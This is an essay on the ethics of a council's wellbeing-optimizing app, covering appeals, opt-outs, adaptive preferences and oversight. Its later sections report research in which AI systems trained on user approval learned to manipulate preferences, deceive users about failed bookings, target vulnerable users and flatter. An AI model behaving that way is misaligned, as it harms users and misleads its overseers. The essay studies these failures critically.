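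The alternatives also have faults, since officials can be biased or inconsistent and simple rules can be crude. The council could still fix some of what Denise objects to by reserving 30 of the 100 places for people in the most severe need, or by drawing lots among everyone above a minimum level of need. Drawing lots would mean admitting that the council can't tell most applicants apart. Wang and colleagues recommend considering such partial lotteries when nobody can reliably predict who will do best.

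### Why a vote may not settle it

Councillors could reply that they approved the objective in a public vote, and that a few unhappy applicants shouldn't be able to reopen it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people need two kinds of control over government. They act like authors when they vote in elections, and like editors when they challenge a particular decision and have it changed. Elections help bring people's shared interests to a government's attention, and challenges help catch policies that are said to serve those interests but don't.

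In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply this idea to AI. They point out that people can share an interest even when most of them don't notice a threat to it, because the threat falls on a small group. Everyone in the town has an interest in getting help with a chronic illness. But if 300 of its 80,000 adults are in Denise's position, they could all vote the same way without changing an election result.

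Pettit thinks people who lose a challenge to a decision should be able to put it down to bad luck, instead of seeing it as a sign that others can impose their will on them. Denise might accept a refusal as bad luck if the council had heard her argument, shown that it gave her interests the same weight as anyone else's, and explained why Callum's larger gain mattered more. An appeal that checks only the arithmetic can't give her those reasons to accept it.

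One democratic objection to letting judges or ombudsmen settle disputes over the objective is that voters didn't elect them to choose the town's priorities. The council could address this by letting an independent panel hear the challenge and send the objective back with reasons, while councillors keep the final vote.

### What a challenge needs in order to work

Cohen and Suzor set out three requirements for public challenge. They write mainly about AI companies, but each requirement would apply to a council.

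People must be able to organize, which is hard when they can't see who shares their problem, as with the tenants of the damp block. The council could put refused applicants in touch with each other if they agree. It could also pay for an independent group to represent them, an option Yurrita and colleagues raise.

Whoever runs the system must not also judge complaints about it, as happened at Facebook. The council's panel would need members whom neither the app team nor its contractors had chosen, and a budget that the team couldn't cut.

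People also need information that doesn't come from the organization they are challenging. The council's dashboard might accurately show that clients' average satisfaction had risen by 0.6 points, but it wouldn't show what happened to people who were refused. An independent survey could follow both clients and refused applicants.

Cohen and Suzor share Abiri's worry about consultations that change nothing. For example, a council might invite residents to comment on the wording of refusal letters but never ask them whether the ranking is right. They also accept that some protest belongs outside official channels, as when activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

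### Capture and delay

Opening the objective to challenge could make the service worse. Groups with lawyers and spare time could win extra weight for their own members at the expense of people no charity represents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with ordinary eligibility rules, when interest groups get their favoured category added. People might also use challenges to delay decisions just because they dislike them. One expert interviewed by Schmude and colleagues thought agencies with a proper process would be "submerged by requests and contestation".

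If the 100 clients gain an average of 0.6 points over a year, stopping the service for six months while a panel deliberates would lose about 30 WELLBYs. The council should therefore keep the service running during a challenge and set a deadline for the panel. It would also need a deadline for its own reply, because much of the delay in the cases that Pi and colleagues collected came from the organizations under challenge.

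The council could also use failed appeals to decide when to reopen the objective. If 40 refused applicants appealed on the same ground as Denise, officers would hold 40 reviews that couldn't succeed. If officers instead recorded each appeal that failed only because of the objective, the council could call one hearing to reconsider it after the twentieth. Nobody would need to hire a lawyer or start a campaign, which would reduce the advantage of well-organized groups.

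A campaign could still flood the council with identical appeals to force a hearing. The panel would therefore have to judge a challenge by its reasons and evidence, regardless of how many people backed it, and participating groups would have to disclose their funders. The panel could also refuse to rehear an argument within a year unless someone brought new evidence. But if the update rule had changed the model in the meantime, the council would have to let people challenge the new version.

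## Is the right to opt out or complain enough?

Denise could also stop using the app. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit is quick and needs no argument, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong.

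Hirschman arrived at this idea by asking why Nigeria's railways performed so badly even though trucks competed with them. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the businesses that shipped cargo, which were the customers most likely to complain, had quickly switched to trucks. The managers didn't care much about the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidized the railways.

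The option to leave can also strengthen a complaint, since a supplier who fears losing a customer has a reason to listen. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) shows that theory alone doesn't determine whether competition raises or lowers the number of complaints. The paper's data on local telephone service support Hirschman's view that people complain less when they can easily switch.

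A platform loses advertising revenue when users leave, though those users may lose touch with friends. When a resident who depends on council support deletes the council's app, the council loses no revenue because she still pays her taxes. She still needs the support, which only the council provides, and moving to another town would be a drastic way to avoid an app. If she stops applying for help, the council may even save money.

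### When unhappy people leave, the average goes up

An optimizer can gain even more when people leave, as when the cheerful messages drove unhappy residents to delete the app. Suppose ten people use the app, and eight rate their lives at 7 and two at 2. If the two unhappy users leave, the average rises from 6 to 7, although nobody's rating has changed.

Before: (8 × 7 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 6.0

After: (8 × 7) ÷ 8 = 7.0

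Suppose a system has ten users, eight with an average wellbeing score of 7 and two with a score of 2. If the two unhappy users opt out, the mean rises from 6.0 to 7.0, but nobody is better off. To reach 7.0 by helping people, the system would have to raise both unhappy users from 2 to 7. Raising them to 4, which would be a remarkable achievement, would only bring the mean to 6.4.

A system rewarded on the mean rating of its current users scores higher when unhappy people leave, so it would learn to repeat whatever it did before they left, such as offering activities they couldn't manage. It could even learn to show the opt-out button most prominently to people with low ratings. Everyone would have the same right to leave, but the app would be pushing out the people it was meant to help.

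The council can remove this incentive by fixing the group at the start of the year and counting everyone in it, including those who leave. If the two leavers keep their last rating of 2, the mean stays at 6.0. But old ratings go out of date. If someone whose last rating was 7 leaves shortly before losing her job, the mean would still include her 7.

It would be better to survey the whole original group again, through an independent body that doesn't pass individual answers to the app team. Some leavers still won't reply. If neither of the two leavers does, the true mean could be anywhere from 5.6 (if both are at 0) to 7.6 (if both are at 10), so the council couldn't claim an improvement on 6.0. The council shouldn't automatically score missing people at 0, because the system would then gain by making it hard to leave.

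English health records show how hard it is to measure the way opt-outs affect data. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (*NHS national data opt-outs*, 2024) studied a month in 2021 when 1.34 million people withdrew their records from research and planning, raising the share who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. Among people in their forties, the share rose from 2.89% to 6.04%. By the end of the month, it ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham.

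Losing 5% of records at random would do little harm. In a hypothetical study of 10 million adults, it would reduce the chance of detecting a particular rise in a rare cancer from 80% to 78%. The greater danger is that the people who opt out differ from those who stay. If anxiety and the cancer both affect whether people opt out, the remaining records could show a link between the two that doesn't exist. Researchers can't correct for this with the data they have, because they can't see the missing records.

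### What opting out doesn't change

A person who opts out is still affected by how the system steers other people. Suppose Ana switches off all personal messages. The app stops steering her directly, but it still sends other residents to the yoga class she attends, and one week she finds it full. The council also still uses booking figures to decide which classes to fund.

The same happens on platforms. Mosseri says chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Constantin replies that professional accounts post so often because the ranked feed rewarded it, and they don't stop when one user turns the ranking off. Polish voters who left Facebook in 2018 still lived with parties that had changed their tone to suit its algorithm.

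### Product traps

Other people's choices can also make it harder to leave. Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, brings together three studies of social media in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026), published in the World Happiness Report 2026. In the first, his own, he asked 215 Facebook users in 2018 how much they would pay to use it for a month. The median answer was $1, and 46% said they would pay nothing. He asked 234 others how much someone would have to pay them to stop for a month, and the median was $59.

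In a larger survey, representative of the US population, people would pay a median of $5 to use Facebook and would demand a median of $98.50 to give it up. That is a ratio of about twenty, compared with about two in many other experiments. Sunstein suspects that some users think they are wasting their time on Facebook, and that many low answers were protests against paying for something that had always been free. He doesn't trust either figure as a measure of wellbeing.

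In the second study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Of the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen half to deactivate. Those who deactivated became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed. The improvement was small, at 25–40% of what therapy typically achieves.

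Yet after a month off Facebook that left them feeling better, the median person still wanted to be paid $86 to stay off for another month, down from $100. Those who had left also knew less about politics. Sunstein suggests that some people accept a little more anxiety in return for news and contact with friends. If so, an optimizer that maximized life satisfaction would push them off Facebook to raise a score that matters less to them than what they would lose.

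The third study helps explain why people stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked hundreds of US college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for a month. On average, students wanted to be paid $59 to quit TikTok on their own and $47 to quit Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to quit TikTok, and $10 for everyone to quit Instagram. Almost two-thirds of active TikTok users and almost half of active Instagram users seemed to be worse off because the platform existed.

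Bursztyn and colleagues' study of students shows that people can freely choose to use something they wish would disappear, which the researchers call a product trap. Sunstein compares it to a party you attend because your friends will be there, though you would rather nobody held it. Many students did gain from the platforms, and the students' answers may not hold for older people or for longer breaks from the platforms.

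If neighbours began using the council's app to arrange lifts and walking groups, residents could find it hard to leave. Few would then opt out, and the council might mistake that for approval. A resident who wanted the whole town to stop using the app could not achieve that by opting out, so she would need a vote.

### The opt-outs people already have

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people opt out of a recommendation algorithm without leaving the platform. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Article 27 requires platforms to make such choices easy to find.

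Meta's version of the opt-out was hard to find and did not last. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), users who chose the other feed also lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that having to choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue" and ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice.

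Meta complied in January 2026. Two months later an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order doesn't cover users elsewhere in the EU. Official audits hadn't helped much. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Meta's auditors inspected Facebook and concluded that the option was "directly and easily accessible".

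There are still no reliable figures on how many people use the non-profiled feed. In August 2025 the European Commission advertised for researchers to find out how often users switch to it. The nearest evidence is about a different tool, the settings that let people in the UK filter what they see on social media. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that 22% of users hadn't heard of these settings and 47% knew about them but had never used them.

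Australia has tried to deal with that inertia through a law, passed in November 2026, that requires platforms to ask new and existing users whether they want a following-only or an algorithmic feed as their default (Channel 4 News, *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, 2026). Because no feed is preset, platforms can't treat a user's failure to change a setting as a choice.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to an organization processing their data. The organization must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. A council would probably claim such grounds, and the resident would be back to arguing with whoever runs the system.

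According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*, more than 44,000 people in England have used the right to opt out or complain to try to keep their records off the NHS Federated Data Platform, which runs on the American company Palantir's software. NHS England promised to respond under data protection law. In November the government confirmed that Palantir would stay until 2029. Doctors' Association UK (2026), in *Palantir*, called this "a missed opportunity". The objections didn't end the contract, though ministers may have had good reasons to keep a platform that hospitals were using.

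Since 2018, patients in England have also been able to stop the NHS using their confidential records for research and planning, without giving a reason and while still receiving care as usual. They can opt out in the NHS App, online, or by phone, email or post. By November 2024, 3,619,104 people had done so, or 5.40% of registered patients, according to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*.

This kind of exit has sometimes worked as voice. Opt-outs surged in 2021 in response to a plan for a central database of family doctors' records, and the NHS delayed the plan, as Kelly reported at the time in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. In August 2026 a health minister told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months, and that mistrust of Palantir worried him (Stanciuc, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, 2026).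 The NHS has a reason to care when patients withdraw their data because it needs the data, whereas the Nigerian railways had no such reason to care about losing cargo.

Even so, an opt-out doesn't show why someone left. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey in which 64% of people who had opted out were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, compared with 52% of people overall. Most of these opt-outs therefore can't be read as simple distrust.

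The opt-out also has limits that patients may not expect. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, said in a statement that the opt-out didn't apply to the Federated Data Platform, because the NHS was using the platform only to support care. The National Data Guardian removed that passage in July 2026 as outside the statement's scope (National Data Guardian, 2026). A patient could easily have opted out to avoid Palantir, which supplies the platform, without realising that the opt-out didn't cover it.

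### What an opt-out must offer

For consent to justify even a low-stakes system, people need to be able to refuse without losing much. They need access to an equal service, and leaving should take little effort or expense and carry no penalty.

An equal service from the council means that Ben can still get debt advice by phone or at a counter, from staff who have the same information as the app. He can't expect personal suggestions if he has opted out of being studied by the system, but he should still be able to see the full list of services.

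Opting out is harder to arrange when places are scarce. Suppose 400 carers apply for 40 places in respite care and 50 of them refuse to let the optimizer score them. The council could set aside 5 places and draw lots among the 50, so that one in ten applicants in each group would get a place. Applicants would have to decide before seeing their scores, or everyone who expected to be turned down would choose the lottery.

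People should be able to opt out once and have that choice last. Amsterdam's judges objected to making people choose repeatedly. In NHS England's public consultation *Cohort 3* (2025), 106 people completed 18 hours of discussion about health data. They similarly wanted one place to opt out, the option to refuse some uses and allow others, and occasional reminders of what they had chosen. Reminders are needed because many people are wrong about what they have chosen. According to *GPDOO numbers* (2026), from the privacy campaign group medConfidential, 20% of people believe they have already opted out, several times the share who have.

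Even a missing message button can penalize residents who opt out. They shouldn't wait longer for an appointment or lose their place on a list because they left the app. They should also keep their right to vote on the objective, petition against it and sit on panels that review it. Otherwise the council would stop hearing from its most dissatisfied residents, as the railways did.

There is a reasonable case against letting people opt out of everything. In the NHS discussions, 77% of participants would have ended the right to withhold data from planning and improving services but kept the right to withhold it from research. Many saw sharing data as part of a social contract with a service that is free to use. Marginalized people, interviewed separately, were more wary, and some feared that others would use the data against them.

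The argument is stronger for counting people than for trying to influence their behavior. The council could reasonably include Ana's bookings in anonymous totals when it decides how many yoga classes to run, because everyone's classes depend on accurate totals. It doesn't need to send her personal messages to do that, so she should be free to refuse them.

Gerver and colleagues found that defaults also influence people who don't want to be nudged, so even with a well-designed opt-out, a resident who has never changed the settings hasn't shown that she consents. The council could ask everyone directly, as Australian platforms must, and send personal messages only to those who say yes. Their agreement would cover those messages but not the system's objective, which also determines which services people who said no can get at the counter.

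## What if the system changes the people whose satisfaction it measures?

When Marta applied for respite care, she rated her life at 5 out of 10. That rating may have been accurate, or it may have been too high because, after years of looking after her husband, she had stopped expecting a day to herself and no longer counted the lack of one against her life.

Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning a preference or level of satisfaction that has adjusted to limited or manipulated circumstances. If Marta adapted, she did so before the council built its app. But a wellbeing optimizer could cause such changes itself, and its score would rise when it did.

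### The fox and the grapes

*Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published 1983) draws on the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks why justice should depend on satisfying people's wants if people tend to want only what they can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his opinion of them is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Yet a utilitarian would have to say that keeping them from him does him no harm, since he doesn't want them.

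The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raise the same problem about poverty and oppression. People may resign themselves to bad conditions to avoid constant frustration, and then report that they are content. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing. Nussbaum would ask whether people can do certain things that matter in any human life. On that view, the council learns less from Marta's 5 than from the fact that she can rarely leave the house.

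The philosopher Serene Khader thinks this argument can go badly wrong. According to the review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she objects to Western feminists, including Nussbaum, who portray women as mere victims of backward cultures. Khader would treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among poor options. In her view, their preferences are a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives, which is no reason to doubt the people's judgement. Marta may have given up on days off because nobody else could look after her husband, and she may have been right. If officials decided that her 5 was "really" a 3, they would be overruling her about her own life. They could dismiss any complaint about the app in the same way.

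Some adaptation is also good for people. A runner whose knees give out may come to love swimming. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that we can identify them by the person's own appraisal of them. The runner is glad she took up swimming, whereas the fox in the fable might be embarrassed to learn that he stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them.

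### Two ways to raise a score

A simple model shows why an optimizer would have trouble with this distinction. Suppose a person's reported satisfaction, S, depends on her conditions, C, and her expectations, E:

S = 5 + C − E

Someone whose conditions match her expectations reports a satisfaction of 5. A tenant in the damp council block has conditions of 3 and expectations of 4, so she reports a 4. The council could spend £100 treating the damp, which would raise her conditions by one point, or £10 on messages telling her that most old buildings are damp and that other tenants manage well, which would lower her expectations by one point.

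| Action | Cost | Conditions | Expectations | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Treat the damp | £100 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Send messages | £10 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With £1,000, the council could raise satisfaction by 10 points through repairs or by 100 points through messages. An optimizer would send messages to lower expectations until gaining another point that way cost more than £100. The funding rule of Frijters and colleagues wouldn't prevent this. If the threshold were one point for every £50, the council would reject the repairs, which cost £100 a point, even if nobody had proposed an alternative.

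The two tenants give the same answer, so the indicator doesn't show which of them has dry walls. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because the formula depends only on the gap between conditions and expectations. A tenant who scores 9 on both reports a 5, and so does a tenant who scores 1 on both. The system could exploit this without any concept of expectations, just by continuing to send the messages that precede higher ratings.

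Lowering someone's expectations can be the right kind of help. If doctors can't cure Denise's pain, a course on living with it may do her more good than anything else. Elster's chapter opens with the prayer that asks for serenity to accept what we can't change and courage to change what we can. The optimizer in this example would ignore this distinction and teach tenants to accept the damp because that was cheaper than treating it.

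### When people use the scale differently

A tenant might also report a higher satisfaction score without feeling better or expecting less. If the app keeps telling her about people with terrible lives, she may start to rate a life like hers a 6.

Economists know this problem from the Easterlin paradox. At any given time, richer people are happier than poorer people, but in many countries average reported life satisfaction has stayed flat through decades of growth. One explanation is that people's aspirations rise with their incomes, leaving them no happier. Another is that people are happier but rate their lives more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has improved. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call the two explanations "observationally equivalent" because both predict the same survey answers.

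Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, compares the satisfaction scale to a ruler. If the ruler stretches, the same object appears shorter. Using about 650,000 observations from a German survey that followed people between 1991 and 2022, Harrison found that the average effect of five events, including bereavement and unemployment, on reported satisfaction fell by about 35%. Either these events now hurt less or the scale has stretched. After allowing for age and how common each event was, Harrison favours the second explanation, but the first remains possible.

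For *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) held long interviews with 100 people about how they choose a number on such a scale. They were testing whether the steps on the scale are equal, and whether a 6 means the same for different people and at different times. As their title indicates, they don't think researchers can assume this.

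Prati and Senik look for changes in how people use the satisfaction scale by asking them to rate their lives in the past, then comparing the answers with what people said at the time. Average reported satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected average had fallen substantially. Their method assumes that people misremember by the same average amount however far back they look.

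The council could use this kind of question without settling the debate among economists. Suppose tenants judge last year's conditions by this year's expectations. Those who got messages would rate last year at 5 + 3 − 3 = 5, the same as now. Those whose damp the council treated would rate last year at 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 and this year at 5. With 0 for last year and 1 for this year, the difference is:

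(5 + C₁ − E₁) − (5 + C₀ − E₁) = C₁ − C₀

Expectations cancel out, leaving only the change in conditions. But the council would have to keep this difference out of the objective, or the optimizer could raise it by persuading tenants that last year was worse than it was.

### Rewards the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. Engineers usually train an AI system to maximize a reward function, a fixed rule that scores each outcome. In this model, the rule depends on θ, the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each action *a* can change θ as well as the state of the world, *s*:

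T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This gives the probability that the world will move to state s′ and the person to θ′. The designers then have to choose which version of the person should score each outcome.

In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see the first one, so he rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer and he rates each later one +100. The total is 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them.

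We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. The same figures could describe a welcome change, such as someone learning to enjoy difficult music. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a defect in each.

| Objective | How it scores what happens | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
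| Final reward | By the preferences they end up with | Ignores what they thought before the system influenced them |
| Initial reward | By the preferences they start with | Can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
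| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone must choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could have, all of which must favour the system at least as much as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

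A system that sticks to people's original preferences can still change those people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and then he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out slow manipulation, but it will use clickbait, which works immediately. Planning further ahead would let the system account for the trust it loses by using clickbait, but would also give it time to benefit from converting Bob.

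ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, handles the damp block fairly well. It would allow repairs, because tenants with high and low expectations would both prefer dry walls. It would block messages that taught tenants to put up with damp if tenants with their old expectations would rather not have received them. But it also blocks an action if even one version of a person would not welcome it, which could rule out most education and therapy. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

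Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how much a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs, or set their short-term wants against their deeper values. People should also be able to endorse the result when they look back. That test relies on the preferences they have at the end, as the final reward objective does, so the limits on influence would have to provide most of the protection. Their proposal is a sketch, and a council would still have to decide how much influence was too much.

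Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one correct objective when preferences change, though they note that people help each other acceptably without one. Their model follows one person at a time, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis to whole populations, where the result also depends on how people are connected. This matters for a council because tenants who stop expecting repairs may persuade their neighbours to do the same.

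### What systems learned from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another AI model. The chatbots behaved well at first in nearly all of the tests, but within a few rounds they were praising self-destructive plans in therapy-style conversations and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

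In one version, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In a town of 80,000 adults, 2% is 1,600 people, but an auditor who checked the messages of 100 of those adults at random would find, on average, two of them.

Adding safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it did improve the chatbots' scores on standard safety tests. In the booking task, filtering bad conversations out of the training data stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

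Williams and colleagues also had one chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily show why a system acted, but this result is a reason to be wary of an optimizer's own account of whom it is helping.

These users were simulations, and they rewarded harm more readily than most people would. But something similar, if milder, happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this and other changes may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert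 testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret what pleased them at first. But by Carroll and colleagues' argument, it could also reward the system for changing users in ways that take longer.

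*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some of them discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot that took their side, and others with a neutral one. At the end, the first group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the second. The difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the simple model, this would mean that expectations rose while conditions stayed the same.

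People still liked chatbots that agreed with them. In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the one that took their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that users preferred a chatbot that validated them, even though it distorted their judgement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users' satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with a deliberately objective AI and 4.41 with the ordinary version. A council that trained its app on residents' ratings would penalize it for telling residents things they didn't want to hear.

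An auditor would therefore need to examine how a system influences people as well as how they rate it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies such influence in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It records how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change.

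### Approval that the system produced

The council says its authority to run the app comes from the residents, who vote on it. But the app has been influencing those residents every day. Suppose 60,000 people vote on whether to keep it, and without its influence 29,400 would vote yes. If three years of messages have made 700 opponents a little more content with how things are, and they vote yes as a result, the app wins by 200 votes, even if none of the messages mentioned the vote.

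The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason not to count such votes. As Aytac (2021) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Williams thought a state must offer everyone subject to it an acceptable justification of its power, or it is merely dominating them. But acceptance "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power". If a government controls the media and persuades people that it deserves to rule, their agreement does not help justify its power, because it used that power to produce the agreement.

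This also means the absence of complaints proves little. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (Hall, 2015) quotes Bernard Williams's observation that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise".

Residents can ignore most messages, so the council could reply that it hasn't coerced anyone. But the council also taxes residents and allocates their housing, and Bernard Williams counted indoctrination by institutions as a use of coercive power. His examples are close to the case of tenants who come to accept damp homes because their landlord keeps telling them to.

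Aytac argues that the principle excludes too much. People may accept a state partly because its power over others supports their sense of identity. Their acceptance comes from the state's power, but the state hasn't coerced them, so Aytac would limit the principle to cases of domination. Schools raise a similar difficulty. Democracies require children to attend school and teach many of them that democracy is good, yet few people would dismiss all adult support for democracy for that reason.

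The principle is more plausible if it depends on how power produces acceptance. If the council treats the damp and tenants then vote for the council, its power has produced their approval, but they have a good reason to approve and can check it by looking at the wall. Tenants whose expectations the app has lowered have no such reason. The philosopher Raymond Geuss proposed asking whether people would still hold a belief after proper reflection. Some of those tenants might change their vote if they saw the messages together with the price of the repairs.

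### Judging from outside the circle

One remedy is to judge the system by what residents wanted before it began to influence them. The council could ask them in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. Many might welcome reminders but refuse messages that compare them with people worse off. Their answers would work well as a limit on the system's methods, but using them to measure its success would hold residents to opinions they had good reason to change. This remedy also doesn't help Marta, whose expectations may have been low from the start. If the council asked again every year, the system would have influenced the later answers.

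Informed deliberation allows for people changing their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow a person's changing moral preferences when the change is legitimate, for example because later answers reflect preferences the person has thought through. The council could show a sample of tenants every message they had received and offer to treat the damp in their homes, then ask what they wanted. This would meet Khader's concern, because the tenants would judge their own preferences.

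Whoever runs the discussion would have influence too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to state preferences in the form their AI system assumed, and found that even rewording a question could shift the answers. Deliberation is also slow, so the council could use it to review types of message but not individual messages.

The council could also check residents' conditions directly. If it measured damp, waiting times and hours of sleep, it would notice that the £10 messages had improved none of them. But a widow who makes new friends may be much better off without any change that an inspector would record. Somebody also has to choose which conditions to measure, and Khader's warning applies to officials who think they know what other people's lives lack. Objective conditions would therefore work better as a check on the satisfaction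 scores than as the system's goal. If satisfaction rose in a block where nothing else had improved, the council would have to find out why.

A comparison group could show what the system had changed. The council would randomly choose some residents to receive no personal messages, though they could still use every service. Suppose that after two years the steered residents rate their lives at 6.6 and the comparison group at 6.1. Both groups also rate the same written description of an imaginary person's life, a method that Harrison describes. If the steered residents give that life 5.4 and the comparison group gives it 5.0, then different standards probably account for 0.4 of the 0.5-point gap. The remaining 0.1 could be a real improvement, but a gap that small is hard to detect.

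This calculation assumes that people judge an invented life by the same standards they use for their own. The system would also have some influence on the comparison group, through neighbours and shared classes. Advertisers and social media platforms steer the group's members too. The comparison could show how far the system had changed people, but not whether the change was good.

The comparison group would still be useful when residents vote on whether to keep the app. If 62% of steered residents and 47% of the comparison group wanted to keep it, the gap could come from the app's influence or from steered residents knowing more about what it does. The council could give both groups the same independent evidence about the app's results and ask again. If a majority of the comparison group then also wanted to keep it, the app's messages would be unlikely to explain that group's approval.

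## How can a legislature oversee a policy that keeps updating itself?

When residents vote on the app, they vote on whichever version is running that day. Their elected councillors, who act as the town's legislature, have the same problem. If they review the app every January and it updates itself daily, the version they approve lasts until the next morning, and by the next review the app will have changed 365 times without a vote.

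### Fast systems and slow legislatures

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration*, describes three ways modern life has sped up. Transport, communication and production get faster. Society, including its institutions and personal relationships, changes more quickly. People's daily lives also speed up, although new technology was supposed to give them more free time. One result is what Rosa calls the "shrinking of the present", meaning that past experience remains a reliable guide to the future for less and less time. In an interview (Torres and Rosa, 2021), he describes acceleration as "a structural requirement" of modern capitalist societies, which need growth and innovation every year whether or not people want a slower life.

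In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, the political theorist William Scheuerman draws on Rosa to argue that faster change makes laws go out of date sooner, because lawmakers have to predict the conditions in which their rules will apply. Formal amendment is slow, so judges often adapt old rules by reinterpreting them. Scheuerman admits that it is hard to say when interpreting a principle becomes inventing a new one, but he thinks the distinction is worth keeping because new principles need public debate.

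In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, Scheuerman argues that a faster world also shifts power from legislatures and courts, which are meant to deliberate, to the executive, which is meant to act quickly.

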